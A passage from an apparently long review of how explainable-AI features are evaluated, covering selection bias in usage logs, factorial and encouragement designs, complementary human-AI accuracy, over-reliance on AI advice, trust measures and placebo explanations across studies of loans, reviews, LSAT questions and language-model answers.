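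In the exploratory study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. They thought aloud, the system logged their clicks, and they filled in a survey. Fifteen tried the local and global explanations one at a time, and the other fifteen had both together. Radensky and colleagues hypothesized only that the conditions would differ, without predicting how.

People who had both global and local explanations agreed more strongly that they could explain how the feed should change than people who had only one. The differences were significant before correction for multiple tests (p = .015 against global, .030 against local), but not after.

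In the comments, nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this of the global explanation. Four used the sidebar to stop the feed from favouring certain authors or topics. Two found local explanations useful when they came across a good paper they hadn't expected. None of these uses amounts to judging whether a recommendation is correct, which is what most experiments on explanations measure.

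The controlled study, with another 30 researchers, used two ready-made feeds. Participants had to pick out irrelevant papers from six recommendations, guess which of three papers the system would wrongly rank last, and again rate whether they could explain how to improve the feed. None of the planned tests found a significant difference between the explanations.

The second study neither confirmed nor refuted the tentative finding from the first. The groups were small, the participants no longer chose their own topics, and the new wording of the question may have sounded more technical. Average agreement fell from 5.36 to 4.83 on the seven-point scale.

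Radensky and colleagues then noticed that, on one of the two feeds, people with both explanations took longer to find irrelevant papers than people with either one alone. They hadn't planned to analyse times, and only 22 people had used that feed. In a small follow-up with time limits, no explanation setting was clearly better than the others.

Neither study can show whether the explanations helped, because every participant had at least one. Radensky and colleagues left out a group without explanations, reasoning that earlier work had already shown that explanations are important for transparency. But that work concerned other systems. Radensky and colleagues also suggest that researchers can judge a paper from its title and may not need an explanation.

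### Why use is not effect

Because people choose when to use an explanation feature, neither heavy use nor poor results among its users can show whether it works.

Suppose the lending program shows its bar chart only when an officer clicks a button, and the bank logs 100 decisions. Officers open the chart on 40 hard applications and skip it on 60 easy ones.

| | Chart opened (hard) | Chart skipped (easy) |
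|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 40 | 60 |
| Correct | 24 (60%) | 54 (90%) |
| Would have been correct without the chart | 22 (55%) | 54 (90%) |

From the first two rows, the chart looks disastrous, since officers who open it are right 30 percentage points less often. But the officers opened it because the applications were hard. Without it they would have been right on 55% of those applications, so the chart helped by 5 points. The gap in the log is the sum of that gain and a 35-point difference in difficulty:

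60 − 90 = (60 − 55) + (55 − 90) = 5 − 35 = −30

The bank can't observe the figure in the last row of the table. If it were 65%, the chart would have done harm, but the log would look the same. The analyst could compare only applications of similar difficulty, using measures such as loan size or the program's confidence. This helps if those measures capture everything that made officers more likely both to open the chart and to make mistakes, but they won't capture an officer's private sense that something is off about an application.

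This pattern appears in Spillner and colleagues' data. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. People took longer when the AI contradicted them, and those students were probably harder to judge, so the gap is not good evidence that thinking longer made people less accurate.

Trust ratings have the same problem. Suppose officers who regularly open the chart rate their trust in the program at 5.5 out of 7, and officers who never open it rate theirs at 4.5. The chart may have raised their trust, or officers who already liked the program may have been more willing to explore it. The bias can also go the other way. If suspicious officers open the chart to check the program, and it raises their trust from 3.5 to 4, they will still trust the program less than colleagues who never open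 it.

Both kinds of selection are plausible in practice. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) interviewed 30 people who had used highlighting and confidence values to check how a program had classified medical articles. Two said they avoided the highlighting when the program's confidence was low, because they didn't think the program was worth using then. Another stopped using the system after finding obvious mistakes. A trust survey of people still using such a feature would leave out anyone who had been put off using it.

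### Getting from use to effect

Researchers can fix this most directly by deciding who gets the feature. When a system has several features, they can switch each on or off independently, which is called a factorial design.

For their film study, Qu and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 40 plot summaries, each with two or three genres assigned by a program. Participants had to say whether all the genres were right. They judged ten films with each of four interfaces, in an order that varied between people. One interface showed only the program's genres, and the others added confidence values, sentence highlighting or both. The study measured average accuracy with each interface.

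| | No highlighting | Highlighting available |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence values | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Confidence values | 57.7% | 62.2% |

Highlighting added 2.7 points without confidence values and 4.5 points with them. Confidence values added nothing by themselves and 1.8 points when highlighting was available. A study comparing only the full and bare interfaces would have shown just the total gain of 4.5 points.

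When highlighting was the only extra feature, people had it switched on 61% of the time, according to the log, and their rating of how understandable the system was rose from 3.92 to 5.59 out of 7. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Only the interface with both features was clearly better than the bare one. Qu and colleagues suggest that people used the confidence values to decide how to read the highlighting, as a quick check when confidence was high and as a reason to look harder when it was low. That is a reasonable guess, but they compared the interfaces in pairs and did not test whether the two features strengthened each other.

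Persuasion alone can't explain the gain, because the program was right about exactly half of the films. People must have become slightly better at telling its correct guesses from its incorrect ones. They still accepted far too many of the guesses, around 70% with every interface.

Researchers can use the same design to study trust. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 people, using a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, some participants could give no feedback, some could correct the program's labels, and some could tell it which words to look for. When the program was right about three-quarters of the time, explanations lowered trust and the chance to give feedback raised it. When it was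 right about 95% of the time, asking people to suggest words lowered their trust if they had seen no explanation. The effect of explanations on trust thus depended on the program's accuracy and on the feedback people could give.

In both designs, random assignment determines whether the feature is available. People may still ignore it, so these designs measure the effect of offering the feature, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. The effect of offering it is more useful to a bank deciding whether to install the chart.

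Sometimes researchers can't take a feature away, for example because the bank has promised every officer an explanation. They can then encourage a random half of the officers to open it, perhaps with a message beside the button. Say that officers without the message open the chart on 40 applications in 100 and get 78 right, while officers with the message open it on 60 and get 79 right. The message produced 20 extra openings and one extra correct decision. If it worked only by getting officers to open the chart, the chart's effect on those extra cases was

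(79 − 78) ÷ (60 − 40) = 1 ÷ 20 = 5 percentage points

Random assignment of the message makes the comparison fair, but the calculation depends on assumptions that the researchers can't fully check. They have to assume that the message doesn't itself lead officers to reread the application or work more carefully, and that it doesn't annoy anyone into opening the chart less. The result also applies only to cases where officers opened the chart because of the message, not to those where they would have opened it anyway.

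The method also needs a lot of data. The two groups differ in accuracy by only a fifth of the effect the researchers want to measure, so detecting the difference requires about 25 times as many decisions as it would in an experiment where one group always opens the chart and the other never does.

### The case for exploring first

Researchers can insist on control groups too early. Greenberg and Buxton (2008), in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, argue this about interface design in general. They regard an early design as an incomplete sketch that will probably lose a test against an established product. The team may then abandon a promising idea, or spend months polishing a mediocre one without considering others.

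Their historical example is Marconi's transatlantic radio test of 1901. The equipment needed balloons to lift the antenna, and the test produced three faint clicks that many scientists took for atmospheric noise. It was a failure as a usability test. No test at the time could have covered broadcasting, which Marconi didn't foresee.

Greenberg and Buxton also think that many controlled evaluations are weaker science than they appear. Researchers often look for a situation that favours the new technique and then show that it works better there. This proves only that at least one such situation exists, and a determined inventor could probably find one. Trying to make the technique fail is a stronger test. A study of explanations could have the same weakness if the researcher picked loan applications on which the program's mistakes happen to be obvious from the chart.

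However, their paper only partly supports exploratory user studies. They criticize laboratory observation as well as controlled experiments, and complain that think-aloud sessions reveal a design's problems more readily than its benefits. For early designs, they prefer critiques by experienced designers, case studies, and reasoned accounts of the design choices.

Shumin Zhai, a researcher in the same field, had answered an earlier attack on usability testing by saying that evaluation, for all its faults, is better than doing nothing. Greenberg and Buxton accept this for many cases, and say it would be just as wrong to drop usability testing altogether. Ghostweather, a blogger who heard them present the paper, raises a practical difficulty in *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008). Reviewers need to recognise good design if they are to accept new designs without a user study, and the blogger doubts that a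 panel of mostly academics has the experience to do so.

How far the argument justifies studying an explanation without a control group depends on how new the explanation is and what people claim about it. SHAP was already established in 2020, when data scientists used it widely and some of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted it for that reason. Designers can reasonably try out a new kind of explanation without a control group, but they need one once they claim that it improves decisions, because that is a claim about the difference between decisions made with and without the explanation.

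Exploratory work also improves the later experiment. Kaur and colleagues could plant realistic errors because they had interviewed data scientists first. Interviews can help explain a disappointing result, too. Qu and colleagues had 30 participants judge 12 medical articles with highlighting and confidence values and 12 without. Participants were 63% accurate with the features and 60% accurate without them, which was not a significant difference. With the features, however, their confidence rose from 3.70 to 5.17 out of 7, and they took about 15 seconds longer per article.

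The interviews suggested possible reasons, which the numbers alone did not show, why the features did so little for accuracy. Eighteen people said that the features gave them little help with borderline articles, which had few highlighted sentences and a confidence value near 50%. A few had taken 50% to mean that the program was fairly confident, when it meant that its classification was no better than a guess. Twelve believed that a brighter colour meant more keywords in the sentence. The researchers could test each possibility by changing the display and running the comparison again.

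### Claims about trust without a baseline

An exploratory study can support some claims about trust without a comparison group. It can report the reasons people give for trusting a system, such as the tool's popularity. It can also show that trust and misunderstanding can occur together, since one clear case is enough. If the study keeps a log, it can show that people accept advice without reading the explanation beside it. But a sample such as eleven volunteers from one company can't reliably show how common any of these findings are.

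A claim that explanations raised or lowered trust needs a baseline. Kaur and colleagues gave their eleven participants a trust questionnaire before and after they answered questions with the tool, and the average rose from 3.70 to 3.90. They drew no conclusion because the sample was small. A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of the change, but it would not have shown the cause, because participants were also getting used to the data and the model between the two ratings and had already explored the tool before the first.

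Because Kaur and colleagues had planted errors in the model, they could observe "over-trust" directly, in the sense that people accepted a model with errors they could have found. "Over-trust" can also mean that the tools made people trust the model more than they otherwise would have. To test that, the study would have needed a group of data scientists who examined the same flawed model without a tool.

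## Experiments that remove only the explanation: accuracy and reliance

By 2021, several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that in eight of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

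When an AI is much better than the people using it, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept the AI's answers. People also have little to contribute, because they would probably miss most of the cases the AI misses.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as its users. Someone who follows such an AI every time does no better than she would alone. To beat both her own score and the AI's, she has to catch some of its mistakes and let it correct some of hers. Beating both scores is called complementary performance, and they argue that explanations meant to improve decisions should aim for it. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, an organisation that cares only about accuracy has no reason to keep the person.

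### Three tasks with matched accuracy

Two of the tasks were the judgements of beer and book reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman later reanalysed, and the third was a set of 20 four-option LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, so the researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time. On the LSAT questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people in the pilot 67%. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's.

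The researchers recruited 1,626 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. In the review tasks they earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus at least 50 cents if they got over 90% right, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

One group worked unaided, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups saw both of these and an explanation. Some saw highlights on the words that supported the AI's answer. Others also saw the words that supported the opposite answer, highlighted in a second colour. An "adaptive" version showed the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for each answer with the help of a test preparation book, because the team found no program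 that could write reasonable ones.

On beer reviews, unaided people averaged 82% accuracy and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%, and people who also saw the words supporting that answer averaged 88%. On all three tasks, every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, meaning it beat both the unaided group and the AI alone. But none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing only the answer and confidence.

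For beer reviews, at least, the groups were large enough to reveal a useful benefit. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points for the effect of the highlighting, so a gain of even one point is unlikely. Better explanations did not change accuracy significantly either. When a researcher chose the adaptive highlighting by hand, however, 53% of participants in the beer task said the explanations helped them, compared with 38% when the AI chose it.

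### Confidence as the baseline

Bansal and colleagues compared the explanations with a baseline that showed the AI's confidence as well as its answer, rather than the answer alone. They included confidence because most models can easily report it and because it tends to be lower when the model's answer is wrong. An explanation might beat the answer alone only because it gives people a rough idea of how sure the AI is, for example if less text is highlighted in reviews the AI is unsure about. A confidence figure could also do this, so the stricter baseline tests whether an explanation is worth adding when people already have that figure.

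In a sample of written comments from all three tasks, 22% of people said they had used the confidence figure. Some had a fixed rule, such as accepting any answer with confidence above 85%. People were about as likely to mention using the figure whether or not they also had an explanation.

A baseline that shows the model's confidence is only as good as the confidence scores. RoBERTa's raw scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, and Bansal and colleagues corrected them using separate data before showing them to participants. In Cau and Spano's loan study, the model was right on two of the four requests where its confidence was high and on three of the four where it was low. High confidence still more than tripled the odds that people would follow the model's recommendations, so on those eight requests it drew them towards the less reliable ones.

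### Right and wrong answers counted separately

The small overall effect in the beer task combines two larger, opposite effects. People who saw the reasons for the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. The same happened with the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a loss of just over five points on the eight cancels a one-point gain on the 42.

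For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% over confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, and participants may have become wary after a few obvious mistakes. In the comments, 30% of people in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. This account fits the data, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

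The book task also shows that people and the AI may not complement each other even when their average accuracy matches, because they also have to make different mistakes. Showing people the AI's answer and confidence improved on their unaided accuracy by 20.1% for the LSAT but by only 2.2% for books, where the AI got few of the difficult reviews right.

Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive explanations to stop people from following the AI when it was unsure. People agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one themselves, and a warning tied to low confidence can't help with mistakes the AI makes confidently.

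Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers analysed comments from participants who had an explanation. Of these participants, 42% said they had used it, but only 5% said they had used it to judge the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they had used the highlighting to read faster. Faster reading may be a benefit, but it would not show up in a study that measures only accuracy.

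### Rules, heatmaps and similar pictures

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 300 people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). Half used census data to judge whether someone had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI was right about 84% of the time on the income task and about 69% of the time on the reoffending task. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule that explained it.

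On the income task, both groups with AI help were significantly more accurate than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. The rules also had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they would have drawn the "reasonable but flawed" conclusion that explanations improve decisions.

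This is weaker evidence that the explanation has no effect than Bansal and colleagues' results. With 50 people per group, and scores that varied as much as the unaided group's on the reoffending task, the study had a good chance of detecting a change in accuracy only if it was about five points or more. The AI was also more accurate than most participants. Only 14 of the 200 people who had its help were more accurate than it, and four of those 14 had seen explanations.

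Neither experiment recorded people's own answer to each case before they saw the AI's advice. Someone who agreed with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants named the bird species in each of 12 photographs, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs (58%), close to people's own accuracy.

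A control group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced the suggestion, a third saw two similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw similar photographs with heatmaps on them.

| | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
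|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| With heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| With similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| With both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Similar photographs seem to have made people more willing to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who saw them were less likely than the control group to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 24.6 points). They were also more willing to accept good advice, but this difference was significant only in comparisons that included the heatmap group. Casolin and colleagues chose their comparisons after collecting the data, so these results need confirmation.

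In a second part of the study, participants guessed the AI's suggestion for new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw similar photographs as the explanation guessed the AI's answer 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw heatmaps. In the first part, however, similar photographs had not helped people reject the AI's wrong suggestions.

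All four groups achieved complementary performance on average, but the averages are misleading. Casolin and colleagues split participants by whether they were less accurate than the AI on their own. The weaker participants improved with the AI's help but did not end up significantly better than the AI. The stronger ones beat the AI but hardly improved, and only those who had seen no explanation showed even weak evidence of a gain. A group can therefore achieve complementary performance on average even if few of its members both improved with the AI's help and outperformed it.

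### Loans, job candidates and car prices

The more recent experiments with charts and rules have not overturned these results. In Cau and Spano's 2025 loan study, people who saw feature attributions were somewhat more accurate (p = .035), but the difference missed the study's threshold of .01, and the comparison group had no AI help.

A second paper by Cau and Spano (2025), *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from that study with data from a task in which people screened job candidates. It used the decisions of 242 people to compare feature attributions for the individual case with explanations based on the model's more general rules. When the AI was right, feature attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.46, and high confidence raised them by a factor of 2.83.

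When the AI is right, however, deciding correctly just means following it, so persuasion alone could explain this result. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the explanation's effect seemed to depend on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, but this finding is based on 133 decisions, with a p-value of .041. Every participant in the analysis received some kind of explanation, so the analysis can't show whether either kind was better than none.

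In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue that explanations can lead people to make worse decisions. They had 200 people use an AI's help to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and 102 of them also saw a SHAP chart. The model was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars, which is no better than chance.

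Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 0.995 times on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to a wrong answer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations do harm by encouraging these attitudes, which partly offsets the benefit of understanding the AI.

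But they assigned only the chart at random, not the attitudes. Someone inclined to defer to machines might rate the AI highly on every question and also switch more often, with or without the chart. The direct comparison shows a much weaker effect. The correlation between seeing the chart and making harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person. With 200 people, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance (p is about .14). The experiment offers a plausible explanation of how explanations might do harm, but it is not good evidence that these ones did.

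### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of removing the explanation. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

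| | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they were more likely to agree with wrong answers than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant.

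Whether explanations or sources improve accuracy more depends on how often the model is right. The model in the experiment was right half the time, and explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points and sources by about 8. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, explanations would add about 9 points and sources about 7. But people would still be more likely to accept the model's mistakes with an explanation than without one.

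Explanations also made people less likely to want to follow up on a wrong answer. When the answer came alone, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. In a real conversation, such a question might have exposed the mistake.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from what the explanations said. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale), so they may have been responding to the presence of a fluent paragraph. But the explanations for wrong answers contained plausible reasons, which could have convinced a careful reader. Only a placebo explanation could separate the two effects.

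There is some evidence that people read the content of the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was self-contradictory. Since the contradictions arose by accident, those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

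In the 2026 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made no clear difference on visual puzzles, but a language model's rationale greatly improved people's answers to LSAT questions. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, by contrast, written arguments brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

The comparison groups may explain part of the contrast. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw the answer and confidence already outperformed the AI. In the 2026 experiment, people who saw only the answer scored well below the AI, so they could have gained more than 11 points by following it every time. Following the AI can't account for the whole improvement, though, because people who saw the rationale outperformed it. Modern rationales may also be more useful than the two-sentence arguments of 2021, but the newer experiment was small and needs repeating.

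### Experts and longer use

Nearly all these participants were crowdworkers, students or other volunteers, and most spent about 15 minutes on the task. The experiments therefore measure how an explanation affects beginners using a system for the first time.

Experts could get more out of an explanation. Bansal and colleagues mention medical experts who saw from an explanation that a model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk of dying from pneumonia, which made them suspicious of the model. Someone without medical training might have accepted the pattern. But expertise may not protect people from bad advice. Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which bird experts were more easily misled than others when the AI suggested the wrong species and showed correct pictures of that species.

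The effect of long use is just as hard to predict. Even within 50 reviews, some of Bansal and colleagues' participants changed how they used the AI, and in different directions. One person in the book task stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers, while one in the beer task decided to follow it every time after making several mistakes alone. Over months, people might learn from the explanations where the AI is weak, or they might stop looking at them. A fifteen-minute experiment can't show which will happen.

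### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A series of experiments from 2023 was more favourable to explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to use an explanation by comparing the effort of checking the AI with the risk of accepting a mistake. Five studies supported this idea, according to a summary by Casolin and colleagues. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance earned them more money.

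The task was to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI marks its proposed route, a person only has to follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. The marked route contains nothing the person couldn't have worked out from the maze, but it makes a mistake much easier to find.

The reasoning behind this can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals a mistake and lets the person correct it, it is worth the effort when

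c < qL

Cau and Spano paid participants a bonus of 12 pence for each correct loan decision and told them that the model was right 83% of the time, so qL was 0.17 × 12, or about 2 pence. At the study's basic pay of £9 an hour, participants earned 2 pence in roughly eight seconds. A participant who cared only about money would have been right to ignore any explanation that took longer than that to check. Low stakes may therefore partly explain poor engagement with explanations in online studies. A loan officer who could lose her bank thousands of pounds has a reason to spend more time on them.

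Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who also co-wrote *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful for decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the model reasons is not enough. They also think most tasks don't permit easy verification, whatever the explanation. A person can confirm that a maze's exit is reachable by following a line drawn through it, but no bar chart can prove that an applicant will repay a loan. If they are right, explanations will rarely produce complementary performance, even with better charts.

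Under the framework of Guo, Ustun and Hullman, the word "only" is open to objection, because a person's expected score can improve even if she can't verify anything. Suppose a bank loses money on average when it lends to people with more than a 30% chance of default. An officer overlooks an applicant's missing credit history and estimates the chance at 20%. The chart draws her attention to the missing history, and she raises her estimate to 40%, which is closer to the truth. She still can't verify that this applicant would default, but if she makes the same correction on many applications, the bank will lose less money.

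Their reanalysis of the fake hotel reviews supports the objection, because highlighting helped people even though no highlighted word can prove that a review is fake. Fok and Weld could reply that the highlighting was a partial form of verification because it helped people judge whether the AI was right. But if any help in judging the answer counts as verification, their claim becomes true by definition and can no longer be used to predict which explanations will fail.

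The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that making an answer easier to check is one way to reduce over-reliance. This fits the maze experiments and Kim and colleagues' study, where 45 people said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked sources. It also helps explain why highlighted words did so little for beer reviews. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, and they could not tell from a few highlighted words whether the rest of it pointed the other way.

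But being able to check is not enough by itself. When Kim and colleagues provided sources, people opened at least one of them only 22% to 28% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, a careful reader could have tested each argument against the question, but finding the flaw in a plausible argument is much harder than following a line through a maze, and only 2% of participants reported using the arguments this way.

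## Trust experiments and empty explanations as a control

Many researchers who study explanations ask people how much they trust the system and count a higher rating as a success. This makes sense only if the ratings predict how people will use the system and the system deserves the trust.

### Ways of measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In a widely used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about an automated system on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust ("The system is reliable") and others suspicion ("The system is deceptive").

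A single question about trust is quicker to answer than a multi-item scale, so researchers can repeat it after every decision. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked people after each case how much they trusted the algorithm, and gave them a five-item scale after every third case. The two measures produced the same pattern. But a single question leaves people to decide what trust means, and whether they are rating the algorithm in general or the answer they have just seen.

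Researchers can also watch what people do. If people answer first, see the AI's answer and then answer again, researchers can count how often people switch when the AI disagrees. If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people's final figure is from the AI's. This behavior is reliance, though some papers call it "demonstrated trust", and it may not change when trust ratings do.

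### Trust in a system that guesses

In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in a worthless system. They told 162 people that a program called SAL3 would help them label data. Each person judged eight cases, deciding, for example, whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 picked its answers at random, and the researchers chose the cases so that half of its answers were right.

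One group saw only SAL3's prediction. The other also saw an explanation, which a separate algorithm generated to support whatever SAL3 had predicted. One explanation was that 86.36% of similar patients in the records were at low risk. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported the prediction, the algorithm instead listed features that would have changed the prediction if their values had been different.

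People who saw explanations rated the statement "I trust the system" higher (p = .005) and were more confident in their final answers (p = .037). They also had about twice the odds of switching to SAL3's answer when it differed from their own (95% CI 1.04 to 4.56). According to the researchers' model, people who had no confidence in their first answer switched about 87% of the time with an explanation and 71% without one.

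None of this extra trust was justified, though a developer who wanted to raise trust would have called these explanations a success. SAL3 was right only half the time, so following it more often, whether it was right or wrong, would leave people's accuracy unchanged on average. If SAL3 had been right less often, the same increase in reliance would have made people less accurate.

The explanations contained real figures, selected to favour the prediction. People may have found the figures convincing, or seeing any explanation may have reassured them. The researchers couldn't tell which, because their only comparison group saw no explanation.

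### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In 2022, Hunsicker and colleagues had 218 people rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They published the study in 2026. All participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was, from 0 to 100%. Half also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had affected the estimate.

For three applicants, the estimate matched a benchmark the researchers had set with the help of psychology graduate students. For the other three, it was 40% too low, and the researchers had shifted the bars downwards to fit the low estimate. A careful reader could have caught some of these errors. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, although the CV showed it was above average.

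People trusted accurate estimates more than inaccurate ones, with average ratings of 2.97 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. The charts made almost no difference to these trust ratings. But when the estimate was inaccurate, people with a chart stayed closer to it in their own ratings than people without one (p = .003). The chart had no significant effect when the estimate was accurate.

If Hunsicker and colleagues had collected only trust ratings, they would have concluded that the charts were harmless. But the charts also made people more willing to accept the algorithm's mistakes. This effect was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. It may have occurred because the charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58).

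The researchers had expected the charts to help people notice errors. They theorized that a wrong estimate violates people's expectations and that this surprise lowers their trust. Wrong estimates did surprise people more, and once the researchers took surprise into account, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust. But the charts didn't make wrong estimates any more surprising.

Surprise also explained less than half of the effect on behaviour. People's ratings were 12.3 points closer to the estimate when it was accurate, and 7.0 of those points remained after the researchers accounted for surprise. The researchers suggest that people shift their own ratings towards a number they see on the screen, even when they didn't expect that number.

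This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. The researchers assigned the accuracy of the estimates but not people's surprise. They also asked about surprise and trust at the same time, so someone who distrusted an estimate might have called it unexpected for that reason. The model they had preregistered was different: in it, accuracy affected trust through the algorithm's perceived competence.

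Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a hint of the opposite pattern, with higher trust ratings but no increase in reliance. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the guesses of a supposed AI, half of which they had arranged to be right. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

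On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 with these explanations and −0.55 without them. But people in both groups switched to the AI's answer only 8% of the time on average when it disagreed with theirs. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations was also more accurate before it saw any AI guesses (70% against 63%), so its members had more reason to stick to their answers.

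Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that people's ratings, and tests in which people predict the AI's output, are poor guides to how well people perform with an AI's help. They recommend measuring the joint performance of the person and the AI directly. If a bank installed the chart its loan officers rated highest, they could make worse decisions than they would with another chart.

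### The copying machine

The case for a placebo explanation goes back to an experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published in 1978. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. The researcher gave either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

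When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. If the experiment had left out the empty reason, people would have seemed to be responding to the researcher's hurry.

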